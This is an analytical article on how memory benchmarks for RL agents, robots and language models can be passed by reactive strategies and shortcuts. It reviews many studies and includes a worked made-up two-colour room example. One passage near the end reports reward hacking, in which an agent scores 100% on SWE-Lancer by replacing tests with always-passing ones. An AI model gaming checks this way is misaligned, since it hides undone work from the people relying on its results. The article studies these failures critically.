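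Mystery Path also needed only a short memory when the start and goal were visible. The agent without memory succeeded in about 11% of episodes, the agents with 4 frames or a step number in about 40%, and the agent with 16 frames learned an effective policy. When Pleines and colleagues hid the start and goal, the simple agents failed, while a recurrent network and a transformer with a longer memory succeeded. The simple agents also failed on Searing Spotlights, and on Mortar Mayhem when the commands appeared only once.

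These failures are good evidence that the tasks need memory, but Pleines and colleagues didn't tune the simple agents' training settings. Such settings can matter a lot, as their work on Searing Spotlights shows. Their recurrent agents initially failed on this task, and they suspected that the moving spotlights disturbed recurrent networks. They then tested a reactive control, a version with everything permanently visible. The agent without memory succeeded in 96% of episodes and the recurrent agent in only 43%, so forgetting couldn't explain the difference.

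The recurrent agent's failures were caused by a step that rescales the estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. Without that step, the agent succeeded every time. The simple agents' failures could have a similar cause.

None of the three full tasks had to be revised to stop a reactive agent from solving it, but Searing Spotlights had other weaknesses. An agent that only has to avoid spotlights can do well by hardly moving, so Pleines and colleagues added coins in the first version to make it cross the room. In the endless version, where a new coin appears after each one is collected, the agent gets immediate feedback when it collects a coin. An agent that remembers where the coin was then knows its own position and can forget its earlier movements. Pleines suggests removing this feedback. In the first version, good agents finish in an average of only 33 steps, so the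 spotlights hardly threaten them. Pleines suggests making the agent collect several coins in a set order.

The endless version of Mortar Mayhem also changes what the agent has to remember. It shows one new command at a time, and the agent must carry out the whole list again after each addition. Pleines and colleagues note that the agent can therefore infer commands from its own past actions. The agent last carried out the first command only one round ago, so it has to remember only that far back, even though the command may have appeared thousands of steps ago.

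The scores on this version can also mislead, because they count repeated commands. The recurrent agent carried out 125 commands, compared with 6 in the original task. Completing the lists of 1 to 15 commands already takes 1 + 2 + ... + 15 = 120, so the agent had reached a list of about 16 commands.

### What the restrictions cost

A task can become so strict that it no longer measures memory alone. In Cherepanov and colleagues' version of MiniGrid Memory, the agent starts at a random point in the corridor. It has to walk to the room containing the object, look at the object, and go to the junction, all within 95 steps. If it fails, it may have forgotten the object, but it may also have run out of time or never visited the room. Starting the agent in front of the cue removes this uncertainty, as it did in the two-colour task. Alternatively, the designer can keep the search and record whether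 the agent saw the cue, to tell failures of search from failures of memory.

A task with no freedom to look around has the opposite problem, since it is unlike most situations in which people would use the agent. A robot in a kitchen can read a label again, leave a cupboard open as a reminder, or carry an object to the place where it will need it. Keeping the cue in view is a useful skill for such a robot, and there is no reason to forbid it in a test meant to predict how well the robot will do its job, but it can hide the difference between two kinds of memory in a test meant to compare them.

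Pleines argues that tasks with one cue to store and one later moment to recall it don't suit reinforcement learning well, because supervised learning can test more efficiently how long a network retains information through noise. This is reasonable if retention is the only question. But a network that retains information well in supervised training may still fail to learn what to store when its only guide is a reward hundreds of steps later.

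In some MIKASA-Robo-VLA tasks, a brief cue appears partway through a longer job, and the robot has to act on it once the job is done. The robot can't wait in a posture that encodes the cue, because it has to keep working. However, it may be able to do the work slightly differently for each cue, for instance by leaving an object a little further to the left. A designer who gives the robot this much freedom still needs to train a reactive agent and check whether it learns to solve the task this way.

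### A two-colour room in five stages

The author made up the following room and its numbers as an illustration. The strategies are the best the author could find, and in the last two stages no reactive strategy can do better.

A column in the room is red or green with equal probability. An episode has 20 rounds. In each round, a red ball and a green ball appear at random places, and both vanish when the agent touches one. The agent earns 1 point for touching the ball that matches the column, loses 1 point for touching the other, and earns nothing if it reaches neither in time. It can turn and walk forwards or backwards. It sees its points, and it can tell which way it is facing because each wall has a different pattern. An agent that always guesses scores 0 on average.

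In the first stage, the column stays in place, so a reactive agent can keep it in view and choose the matching ball. If it does this in 18 rounds and guesses in the other two, it scores 18.

In the second stage, the column disappears before the first round. The reactive agent now stores the colour in its heading. It faces the north wall for the rest of the episode if the column was red, and the south wall if it was green. It can still reach most of the room by walking backwards and making small turns. Suppose it reaches a ball in time in 80% of the rounds, for a score of 16.

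Suppose also that the agent misses the column in one episode out of five. In those episodes it faces east, touches a red ball and checks the display. If it has gained a point, it turns north, and otherwise it turns south. This uses up about one round, so it scores about 15 in those episodes, and its overall average is still close to 16.

In the third stage, after the column disappears, the environment moves the agent to the centre of the room and turns it to face east. The agent's heading then no longer indicates the colour, but the agent can work out the colour from one test touch and the display, as before. It now does this in every episode and scores about 15.

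In the fourth stage, the designer also removes the display. After the reset, nothing the agent can see depends on the colour of the column, and touching the right ball looks the same as touching the wrong one. We therefore know, without searching through policies, that every reactive policy has an even chance of being right at each touch and scores exactly 0 on average.

However, removing the display also hurts agents with memory. With the display, an agent that missed the column could find the colour with a single guess and remember it, but without the display it has to guess in all 20 rounds. If it misses the column in one episode out of five, even an agent with perfect memory scores only 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average.

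The fifth stage fixes this by starting the agent in front of the column and freezing it until the column disappears. An agent with perfect memory scores 20 again, and a reactive agent still scores 0.

| Stage | Change | Best reactive strategy | Reactive score | Score with perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, the column stays | Keep the column in view | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | The column disappears | Store the colour in the heading | About 16 | 19.8 |
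| 3 | The agent's pose resets | Guess once, read the display, then use the heading | About 15 | 19.8 |
| 4 | The display goes | Guess | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | The agent starts frozen, facing the column | Guess | 0 | 20 |

The reset in the third stage lowers the reactive score by only about 1 point, but removing the display would not have been enough without it. The reactive agent could still have stored the colour in its heading whenever it saw the column, for a score of 0.8 × 16, or about 13. The agent keeps most of its points unless the designer makes both changes, which leave it with none. The freeze in the fifth stage makes the reset unnecessary, because the agent can no longer turn while the column is visible, but the designer still has to remove the display.

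## What a score on a redesigned task shows

In the last version of the made-up room, a reactive agent can only guess, so an agent that scores well must be using earlier observations. The score doesn't show how much longer the agent could have remembered the cue. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent with a good memory can fail for other reasons.

### How far back a pass reaches

A transformer whose window covers the whole episode still has the cue among its inputs when it acts. It has to pick the cue out of perhaps a hundred observations and use it, which a reactive agent can't do. But it hasn't had to remember anything from outside its window, so its success doesn't show whether it could use cues that lie further back.

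Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, turn this into a condition with two numbers. The context length K is the number of steps the agent can process at once, counting the current one. It is 1 for a reactive agent and also for a recurrent network, because the network's summary of earlier steps doesn't count. The correlation horizon ξ is the distance from the cue to the decision:

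ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

The cue appears at step t_e and ends Δt steps later, and the agent decides at step t_r. The task tests short-term memory if ξ ≤ K and long-term memory if ξ > K. In the long-term case, the agent needs a way to carry information from beyond its window.

In the noisy T-maze with corridors of 100 to 109 steps, the hint lasts a single step, so Δt is 0 and a corridor of length L has a horizon of L + 1. The horizons therefore run from 101 to 110. The table shows what an agent could score if it used its window perfectly and remembered nothing else.

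| Window K | Type of memory tested | Best score from the window alone |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Long-term only | +0.5 |
| 105 | Long-term in half of the episodes | +2.25 |
| 110 or more | Short-term only | +4 |

With K = 105, the window reaches the hint in corridors of 100 to 104 steps, which make up half of all corridors. The agent always turns correctly in these and does so half the time in the others, so it turns correctly in 75% of episodes and scores 7 × 0.75 − 3 = +2.25. A tester could easily mistake this score for a sign of long-term memory that sometimes fails.

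Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of confusion in MiniGrid Memory, using a transformer with a window of 22 or 14 steps. With a fixed horizon of 22, the agent with the 14-step window failed. When the corridor length varied and the horizons ranged from 7 to 22, both agents had high success rates. A tester can avoid this by fixing the horizon above K or reporting success separately for each horizon.

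Many tasks mix horizons in this way. For the two-colour Doom task, Cherepanov and colleagues give horizons from 2 to 2,055 steps. The lower end is 2 because the agent may pick up an item just after losing sight of the column. The task's total score is therefore a pure test of long-term memory only for an agent with K = 1.

Even with ξ > K, an agent may pass without memory beyond its window if it can relay the cue. Suppose an agent with a window of 14 steps has time to spare in a corridor. It could bump into the left wall every ten steps if the hint was left, and into the right wall otherwise. Its window would then always contain a bump that shows which hint it saw. The Doom transformer with an attention span of 100 may have relayed the colour through its pickups in a similar way. Cherepanov and colleagues' T-maze prevents this by giving the agent only just enough steps to reach the end.

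The term "long-term" can also mislead, because its meaning depends on the agent. For a recurrent network, even a cue from the previous step counts as long-term. *μVLA* (2026) adds recurrent memory to a vision-language-action model and tests it on RememberColor5, the task with five coloured cubes. The model trained with a cue and a wait of 1 to 5 steps each. It succeeded in 93% of episodes when each lasted 3 steps, which is enough to pass a long-term test by the definition above. When each lasted 20 steps, its success rate fell by about three quarters, to near the 20% expected from guessing.

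A curve of success against delay is more informative than a single score. Cherepanov and colleagues plotted this curve for two models that learned the T-maze from recorded episodes. A Decision Transformer, whose context window was as long as its training episodes, failed when the corridor was longer than that window. A recurrent LSTM trained on short corridors still succeeded in much longer ones. But with training corridors of 600 or 900 steps, the LSTM failed to learn the task and the transformer did well. If they had tested only on the training lengths, the transformer would have looked like the model with the better long-term memory.

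### Why an agent with enough memory can fail

An agent may be able to remember a cue but never learn to go and look at it. This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines separate lengths for memory and credit assignment.

A policy's memory length is the smallest n for which its action depends only on the last n observations and the actions between them. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs no more memory than it takes to predict the next reward and observation. That policy may need much less memory than this. In Repeat First, the right answer at every step is the first thing the agent saw, up to 831 steps earlier. Yet Ni and colleagues estimate that an optimal policy has a memory length of only 2, since the agent can repeat its own last answer.

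The credit assignment length is the smallest number of future steps over which the best action earns strictly more reward than any worse one. It is 1 if a mistake brings an immediate penalty. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the length at the first step is the whole episode.

Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes that differ almost only in credit assignment length. In the passive version, the agent starts at the cue and loses a little reward whenever it falls behind a steady walk to the junction. In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start, and the rest of the corridor is to the right. Stepping left to see the cue earns nothing until the final turn, so the credit assignment length is the whole episode. In both versions, the best reactive policy earns 0.5 and the best policy with memory earns 1.

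Ni and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on both the passive and active mazes. In the passive maze, the transformers succeeded with episodes of up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both architectures failed at 250 steps. The transformers had enough memory for that length, and their scores showed that they reached the junction, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. They gave every agent a window as long as the episode, so by the condition above, even the 1,500-step result shows only short-term memory.

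The active maze is hard partly because the agent has to learn both to find the cue and to use it at the junction. Finding the cue doesn't help until the agent can use it, and the agent can learn to use it only from episodes in which it happened to see it. A designer can avoid this problem by starting the agent in front of the cue, as in the fifth stage of the made-up room. If an agent fails when it has to find the cue but succeeds after the same delay when it starts in front of it, the delay isn't causing the failure.

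Total reward can also hide a failure of memory. In another task from Ni and colleagues, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, and then has to choose the door of that colour. With long delays, the transformers earned much more reward than the LSTMs, mostly by collecting more apples. They chose the right door only slightly more often than the LSTMs did, and their success rate was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

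Robots can also fail because they lack the necessary motor skill. Testing an agent that receives the cue at every step helps identify such cases. *μVLA* includes such an agent, a memoryless model that always sees the first image of the episode alongside the current one. On five tasks the models had not trained on, such as picking up a cup or grabbing a rolling ball, this model succeeded in at most 1% of episodes. The recurrent models also failed on these tasks, but that is not evidence that they forgot anything.

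Carrying out several planned actions from one image helped π0.5 in the shell game, but it can also cause failure, because a brief cue can appear and disappear before the robot takes another image. A recurrent model's memory may also depend on regular updates. The recurrent model in *μVLA* was trained with one update per step, but it updates only once every eight steps when it carries out eight actions from each image.

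*μVLA* measured the effect on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in which the current image shows everything the robot needs. On the suite of long tasks, success fell from 95.8% to 5.4% when the model carried out eight actions per image. The model can't have failed by forgetting a cue, because those tasks don't require memory, but the same fall on a memory task would have looked like forgetting.

### Replacing an old cue

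The tasks so far require the agent to keep a cue. Many real tasks also require it to discard an outdated one. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) warns that a benchmark may test one aspect of memory repeatedly and miss an agent's weakness in another.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests updating with the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors with a junction at the end of each. Every corridor starts with a new hint, and only the latest hint matters. An episode counts as a success if the agent gets through all the corridors, so an agent that guesses succeeds in half of one-corridor episodes and 1 in 1,024 ten-corridor episodes.

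The table shows success rates for corridors that were either exactly 10 steps long or a random length from 1 to 10 steps. FFM is a memory whose traces fade over time. SHM is a memory matrix that learns which of its contents to strengthen or weaken, and GTrXL is a transformer that reuses stored internal states.

| Agent | 1 fixed corridor | 10 fixed corridors | 1 varied corridor | 10 varied corridors |
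|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FFM | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHM | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Reactive agent | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Only the LSTM reliably replaced old hints when the corridor lengths varied. This is good evidence that it can update its memory, although the hint was never much more than 10 steps back. FFM is the clearest case of an agent that could retain a hint but not update it, since it scored perfectly with one corridor of varied length and zero with three.

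With corridors of fixed length, an agent may not have to replace old hints in memory. The current hint is always the same number of steps back when the agent reaches the junction, so the agent can look that far back and ignore the rest. This doesn't work when the lengths vary, which may be why FFM coped with ten fixed corridors but not with varied ones. However, the reactive agent scored only 0.24 with one varied corridor, when competent guessing would give 0.5, so varying the length also makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

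GTrXL's failure is weaker evidence. With a single corridor, it did no better than guessing, so it had not learned to retain a hint, let alone replace one. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trains badly when rewards are rare. Its results were also erratic. When each corridor had length 5, it succeeded in 4% of episodes with five corridors but 61% with ten, far too often for guessing. Some training runs must have produced an agent that used each new hint, so the study doesn't show that transformers can't do this.

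Small differences between the agents also call for caution. Shchendrigin and colleagues describe ten training runs per setting, but report one LSTM result as 0.69 with a standard error of 0.31. Ten scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard error above about 0.15, whereas 0.31 would fit about three runs.

They attribute the LSTM's success to its gates, which learn what to keep and what to discard. In a follow-up, a plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few settings. A GRU, which has fewer gates than an LSTM, performed between the two. This fits their explanation, but gates also make recurrent networks easier to train, and the comparison doesn't separate that benefit from better forgetting.

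In their second task, Color-Cubes, the agent must visit cubes of given colours on a grid while other cubes jump to new places. With three cubes, every agent scored zero. With a single cube and nothing to update, the LSTM scored 0.52, while the other three agents with memory scored 1.00. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in the grid task itself. Showing an agent the up-to-date map at every step would reveal whether the harder versions are too difficult even when no memory is needed.

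### Robot benchmarks in late 2026

Two robot studies from 2026 report large gains from memory. *μVLA* reports that average success on five training tasks rises from 42% without memory to 84% with it. But the model that scored 42% trained on single steps in shuffled order, while the recurrent model trained on whole episodes in sequence. A memoryless model trained the same way as the recurrent one reached 48%, so the gain from memory is 36 points rather than 42. The table compares these two models with the one that always sees the first image.

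| Task | Matched memoryless model | Recurrent model | Memoryless model with first image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellGamePush | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| InterceptMedium | 39% | 47% | 45% |
| TakeItBack | 87% | 99% | 94% |
| RememberColor5 | 9% | 93% | 96% |
| RememberShapeAndColor3x3 | 13% | 86% | 91% |
| Average | 48% | 84% | 85% |

This comparison isolates memory well because the models share a pretrained network and a training method but differ in whether they carry information between steps. *μVLA* picked the best of several recurrent settings, which slightly favours the recurrent model, but this can't explain the 84-point gap on RememberColor5. The two Remember tasks account for about 86% of the total gain. On the other three tasks, the memoryless model already did much of what the recurrent one did.

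Replacing the model's memory with random noise supports the same conclusion, but only to a limited extent. The noise cut success from 94% to 9% on RememberColor5 and from 99% to 21% on TakeItBack. The model therefore relied on its memory in both tasks, but this doesn't show that both tasks require memory, since a memoryless model succeeded in 87% of TakeItBack episodes. The 9% is also below the 20% expected from guessing a colour, so the noise probably disrupted the robot's movements as well as removing the cue.

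On 11 held-out tasks that called for the same kinds of memory, average success rose from the matched model's 7% to 23%. The final score is low mostly for reasons other than memory, because even the model that always saw the first image reached only 24%. Where the robot had the motor skills, memory helped a great deal, raising success from 19% to 92% when there were three colours to choose from instead of five. On seven tasks that needed a different kind of memory, such as remembering only a shape or keeping track of a rotation, average success rose from 7% to 16%.

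The results also depended heavily on how many steps back the learning signal travelled during training. The 84% came from a model trained with 2 steps. With 1 step or 8, the same design averaged 57%, only 9 points above the matched memoryless model. Researchers who tried only those two settings could have concluded that this kind of memory helped little.

The other study, *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues, 2026), moves the problem to a simulated kitchen, where a robot on wheels must act on something it saw earlier. The best of five models with memory, HAMLET, averaged 10.7% over six tasks, against 1.8% for a memoryless π0.5. This comparison doesn't isolate memory, because HAMLET also uses a different pretrained network, GR00T N1.6, and different training settings. Volovikov and colleagues say that HAMLET's better handling of objects contributed to its score.

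The scores are also low compared with what a skilled robot could achieve by guessing. In the table, the guessing rates for SameDrawer, Veggie and DepthRecall come from Volovikov and colleagues, and the others follow from the task rules. MemER, the second-best model, uses stored images to choose its next subgoal.

| Task | What the robot must remember | Skilled guessing | Memoryless π0.5 | HAMLET | MemER |
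|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeItBack | Where a cup stood | Up to 44% | 7% | 30% | 34% |
| SameDrawer | Which of four drawers was open | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CabinetSearch | Which cabinets it has searched | 50% | 4% | 21% | 6% |
| Veggie | Which of three vegetables a picture showed | 33% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| SeasonDish | Which shaker to use and how often to shake it | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DepthRecall | The order of four containers | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

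In TakeItBack, the cup starts somewhere along 68 cm of counter and must end up within 15 cm of that place, so a robot that always put it in the same well-chosen spot could succeed for starting places along 30 of the 68 cm. In CabinetSearch, the robot fails if it reopens a cabinet. A robot that picked one of the five doors at random each time would find the can before reopening a cabinet in about half of the episodes. One that always opened the same door first would find the can there in 20% of episodes, without having to remember a search. HAMLET scored 21%.

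No model beat skilled guessing on any task. As with π0.5 on the tabletop tasks, the scores alone don't show whether the models forgot the cues or handled the objects badly. However, some behavior suggests that cues were ignored. In SameDrawer, HAMLET mostly chose the bottom drawer, regardless of which one had been open.

HAMLET's settings make it even less likely that its lead comes from remembering the cues. It receives the current observation and those from 16, 32 and 48 steps earlier, the oldest of which is from 4.8 seconds before. In the demonstrations of Veggie, the robot grasped the vegetable 30 to 43 seconds after the picture disappeared. If HAMLET worked at a similar pace, the cue was far outside its window by then. It could still have relayed the cue through its movements, because the robot is free to drive while the picture is up. It could also have guessed, and led because it handled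 the vegetables better than the others did.

Two other models with memory are much closer in design to the memoryless one, since they use the same pretrained network and nearly the same training. One keeps 32 images spread over the episode so far and averaged 3.2%. The other keeps the parts of images that change most and averaged 1.8%, the same as the memoryless model. The first model's advantage comes entirely from TakeItBack, where it succeeded in 16 of 100 episodes and the memoryless model succeeded in 7. That difference is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence because a difference could have appeared on any of six tasks. Measuring how much memory contributes to HAMLET's score would require training the same GR00T network without the memory.

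## Benchmarks that yield to a simpler strategy than intended

An agent can solve the two-colour Doom task without memory by watching the column, so solving the task doesn't show that the agent has memory. The designers meant the task to need memory but didn't know that it did. Researchers in other areas of AI have also mistaken success on a task for proof of the ability it was meant to test, in one case with a benchmark that hundreds of papers cite.

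Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. The argument above relies on the "only if" part of this definition. They examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found problems with task validity in seven. Those problems include tasks that even a capable agent can't solve, as well as tasks that an agent can solve without the ability.

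*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the wider phenomenon with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to rely on the shapes' positions rather than their appearance, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the positions changed.

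Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differs systematically from it. The definition concerns transfer rather than ability, but it also covers the Doom agent, because watching the column stops working when the column disappears. They advise against crediting a model with an advanced ability if a shortcut would explain the score equally well. One way to check whether it would is to test a baseline that lacks the ability.

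### Questions that a model can answer without looking

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It is supposed to walk to the car and look. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand et al., 2018) tested methods that answer from the question alone. One finds the same question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gives its most common answer.

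| Method | Start 10 steps away | Start 30 steps away | Start 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Most common answer to the same question | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Best agent that walks and looks | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% |

The agent that could see did better only when it started close to the object. The lookup works because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appear in the training data, and many have one answer that is much more common than the others. The benchmark's designers removed questions with very predictable answers, but their threshold was lenient. They kept questions whose answers had a normalised entropy of at least 0.5, which a question with two possible answers can meet even if one of them is right 89% of the time.

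Anand and colleagues also estimated a ceiling by giving a model the last five frames of an ideal route to the object. The model scored 56.5%, only 8 points more than the lookup. Perfect vision might add more than that, since the frames didn't always show the object well, but the lookup got most of the score without using any images.

*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) points out that the blindfold method can't navigate and recommends judging agents on navigation as well as answers. Judging navigation would expose an agent that never moves, but an agent could walk to the car and still answer from the question alone. Repainting the car and asking again would be a better test.

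Natural language inference has a similar problem. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, paid workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier could predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone.

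They attribute this to the workers' writing habits. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the "neither" hypothesis adds that she does it to help provide for her family. An invented motive like this is a clue to the label. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same approach on ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

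Researchers have tried several repairs. *HypoNLI* (2020) mentions encouraging more varied writing, collecting data in several rounds, and removing examples whose wording reveals the label. Using language models to write the hypotheses has not helped. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds similar clues in the hypotheses they write. For comparison, it reports that on SNLI, a model based only on which words occur reaches 64% accuracy and a small language model reaches 72%, while guessing would give about a third.

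Image benchmarks still had this problem in 2026. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat all the large models on new questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

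The figure of 70–80% somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 41.5 and 23.8 points, so the model still kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy without images.

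To repair a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, but many of those questions may have been sound, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions.

The filter also keeps the questions the models tend to get wrong. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute, or using them for models that were not used in the filtering.

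### Predictable starts and generous scoring

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small battle and sees only its surroundings. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step. These agents learned a good policy on 10 of the 14 maps, and on some maps they won as often as agents that could see their surroundings.

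This was possible because every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places, and little after that was random. If nothing is random, the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows, so a fixed list of actions can do as well as any policy. The time-only agent is almost the opposite of a reactive agent, since it receives the current timestep but no observation of the map.

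SMACv2, the redesigned benchmark, randomizes the teams and starting positions. The time-only agent did not learn a good policy on any of its maps, including those where agents with normal observations often won. This is good evidence that the redesign blocked the time-only strategy.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent and reactive agents on 37 cooperative scenarios, including nine older StarCraft-style maps and three in the style of SMACv2. Memory significantly improved the score in 16 scenarios, including all 12 of these maps. In the other 21, memory may be unnecessary, or the recurrent agents may not have learned to use it. Tessera and colleagues suspect the second explanation for the card game Hanabi.

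They also measured whether one agent's information helps to predict a teammate's action when the teammate's own information is already taken into account. It did on six of the nine older maps and two of the three newer ones, so they suggest that the redesign may not have made private information more important. But three newer maps are too few for the comparison to show much. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise calls SMACv2 a significant improvement that could require still more use of history.

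The scoring rule can also create a shortcut. In τ-bench, a language model acts as a customer-service agent and can change a database of orders or bookings. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as a success if the database stays unchanged, so an agent can pass it by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%.

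Some later models also scored below this floor. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the 50 airline tasks, but 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. GPT-5 and o3 must have made unwanted changes or otherwise failed on some tasks that an idle agent passes, but they may also have completed tasks that it can't. The idle agent passes all 19 tasks that need no change and fails the other 31, so separate scores for the two groups would show whether they did.

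The next version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), added separate checks on the agent's actions and on what it tells the customer. An agent that does nothing fails any task with a check for a required action or message, but it would still pass a task whose only check is that the database is unchanged.

### Memory tests for language and video models

LoCoMo tests whether a system can recall facts from long conversations that span many sessions. It contains ten conversations averaging about 16,000 tokens, or word fragments, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports that it usually has 1,540 test questions. Developers use LoCoMo to compare memory systems, which store parts of a conversation and retrieve them later. But a model that can take in 16,000 tokens at once can reread the whole conversation for every question. In the terms used earlier for agents, the cue never leaves the model's window, so LoCoMo tests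 only such a model's short-term memory.

Researchers disagree about how well rereading works. *Mem0* (Chhikara et al., 2025) uses it as a reference point for a memory system. *ENGRAM* (2025) describes it as an upper bound, while *MemMachine* (2026) cites evidence that memory systems beat it, because models often overlook information in the middle of a long text. A memory system's win would show that it helps the model find the relevant passage, but not that the task requires information from outside the window.

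*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that LoCoMo scores have risen from 32.1% for GPT-4-turbo in the original paper to 91.6% for a recent version of Mem0, compared with 87.9% for people. The underlying language models also changed, so better memory may explain only part of the rise. A tester could measure the memory system's contribution by running the same model with the memory system, with the whole conversation, and with no conversation.

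One fix is to use longer histories, as the LongMemEval benchmark does, but this works only until models can read those too. *T-Mem* (2026) explains that LoCoMo-Plus takes another approach, adding questions linked to their cues by a story or a cause instead of shared words. A simple word search can't find these cues, but a model that receives the whole conversation still has them in its input.

A similar dispute has arisen over video. *Cambrian-S* (Yang et al., 2025) introduced two benchmarks meant to require a lasting representation of the spaces in a long video. In the first, an object such as a teddy bear appears in four places during a video of 10 minutes to 4 hours, and the model must choose the correct order of the places from four options.

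Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, solved Yang and colleagues' task with a simple program. It looks at one frame per second, keeps the four that best match the object's name, and picks the answer option that best matches those frames in order. It scored 98.3% on the 10-minute videos and about 95% on the 4-hour ones, while Yang and colleagues' own model scored 45.0% on the 10-minute videos. The program needs only enough memory to hold four frames.

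In the second benchmark, a model must count the different objects of some kind, such as chairs, that appear in a video. Udandarao and colleagues joined copies of each 10-minute video end to end, which adds no new objects. After five repeats, the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' model fell from 42% to 0%, and its counts rose with the number of repeats. The model starts a new count whenever the scene seems to change and then adds up the counts, which works only if the video never returns to an earlier room.

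### How the memory case differs

Most of these tests withhold something that the intended ability needs, such as the image, the premise or the enemy's position, and much of the score remains. Training a reactive agent on a memory task similarly withholds memory. In embodied question answering and language inference, the regularity is already in the data, where anyone can find it by counting answers or words, but in a memory task the agent may create it through its own actions.

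In the two-lane T-maze, let C be the hint and O the observation at the junction. Their mutual information depends on the agent's policy π, so we write it as I_π(C; O).

- If the agent always walks in the left lane, or chooses a lane at random, I_π(C; O) = 0 bits.
- If it walks in the lane on the hinted side, I_π(C; O) = 1 bit, which is enough to choose correctly every time.

The designer needs to know the maximum of I_π(C; O) over all policies, and recordings of the first kind of agent would give no information about it, no matter how many were collected.

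This case most closely resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. In both examples, as in Doom, the agent's own actions create the shortcut. But the SWE-Lancer agent would complete none of the work, whereas an agent that watches the column in Doom still collects the right items.

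### Is the strategy a fault?

Arguably, nothing is wrong with the Doom agent's behaviour. It pursues the reward it was given, and it can't forget the colour while looking at it. On this view, the only mistake is to call the score a measure of memory. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

Whether watching the column is a good strategy also depends on where the agent will work. Tessera and colleagues make a similar point about teams that rely on fixed conventions instead of observations. Such teams may cope well with noisy sensors but fail when a partner behaves differently. An agent that watches the column has a different weakness, since it needs a clear view.

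The case against the benchmark is that it can't guide work on memory. Suppose an agent has the column in view for 90% of its pickups and chooses correctly with probability a in the rest. With +1 for a matching item and −1 for a wrong one, its average reward per item is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (2a − 1)

With the shortcut, the average is 0.9 with no memory (a = 0.5) and 1 with perfect memory (a = 1). If the column is never in view at a pickup, the average is 2a − 1, which runs from 0 to 1. The shortcut therefore makes the difference between two memory designs ten times smaller. If scores vary as much from episode to episode in both cases, detecting that difference takes about 100 times as many episodes. The agent also gains less reward in training from better memory, because memory affects only a tenth of its pickups.

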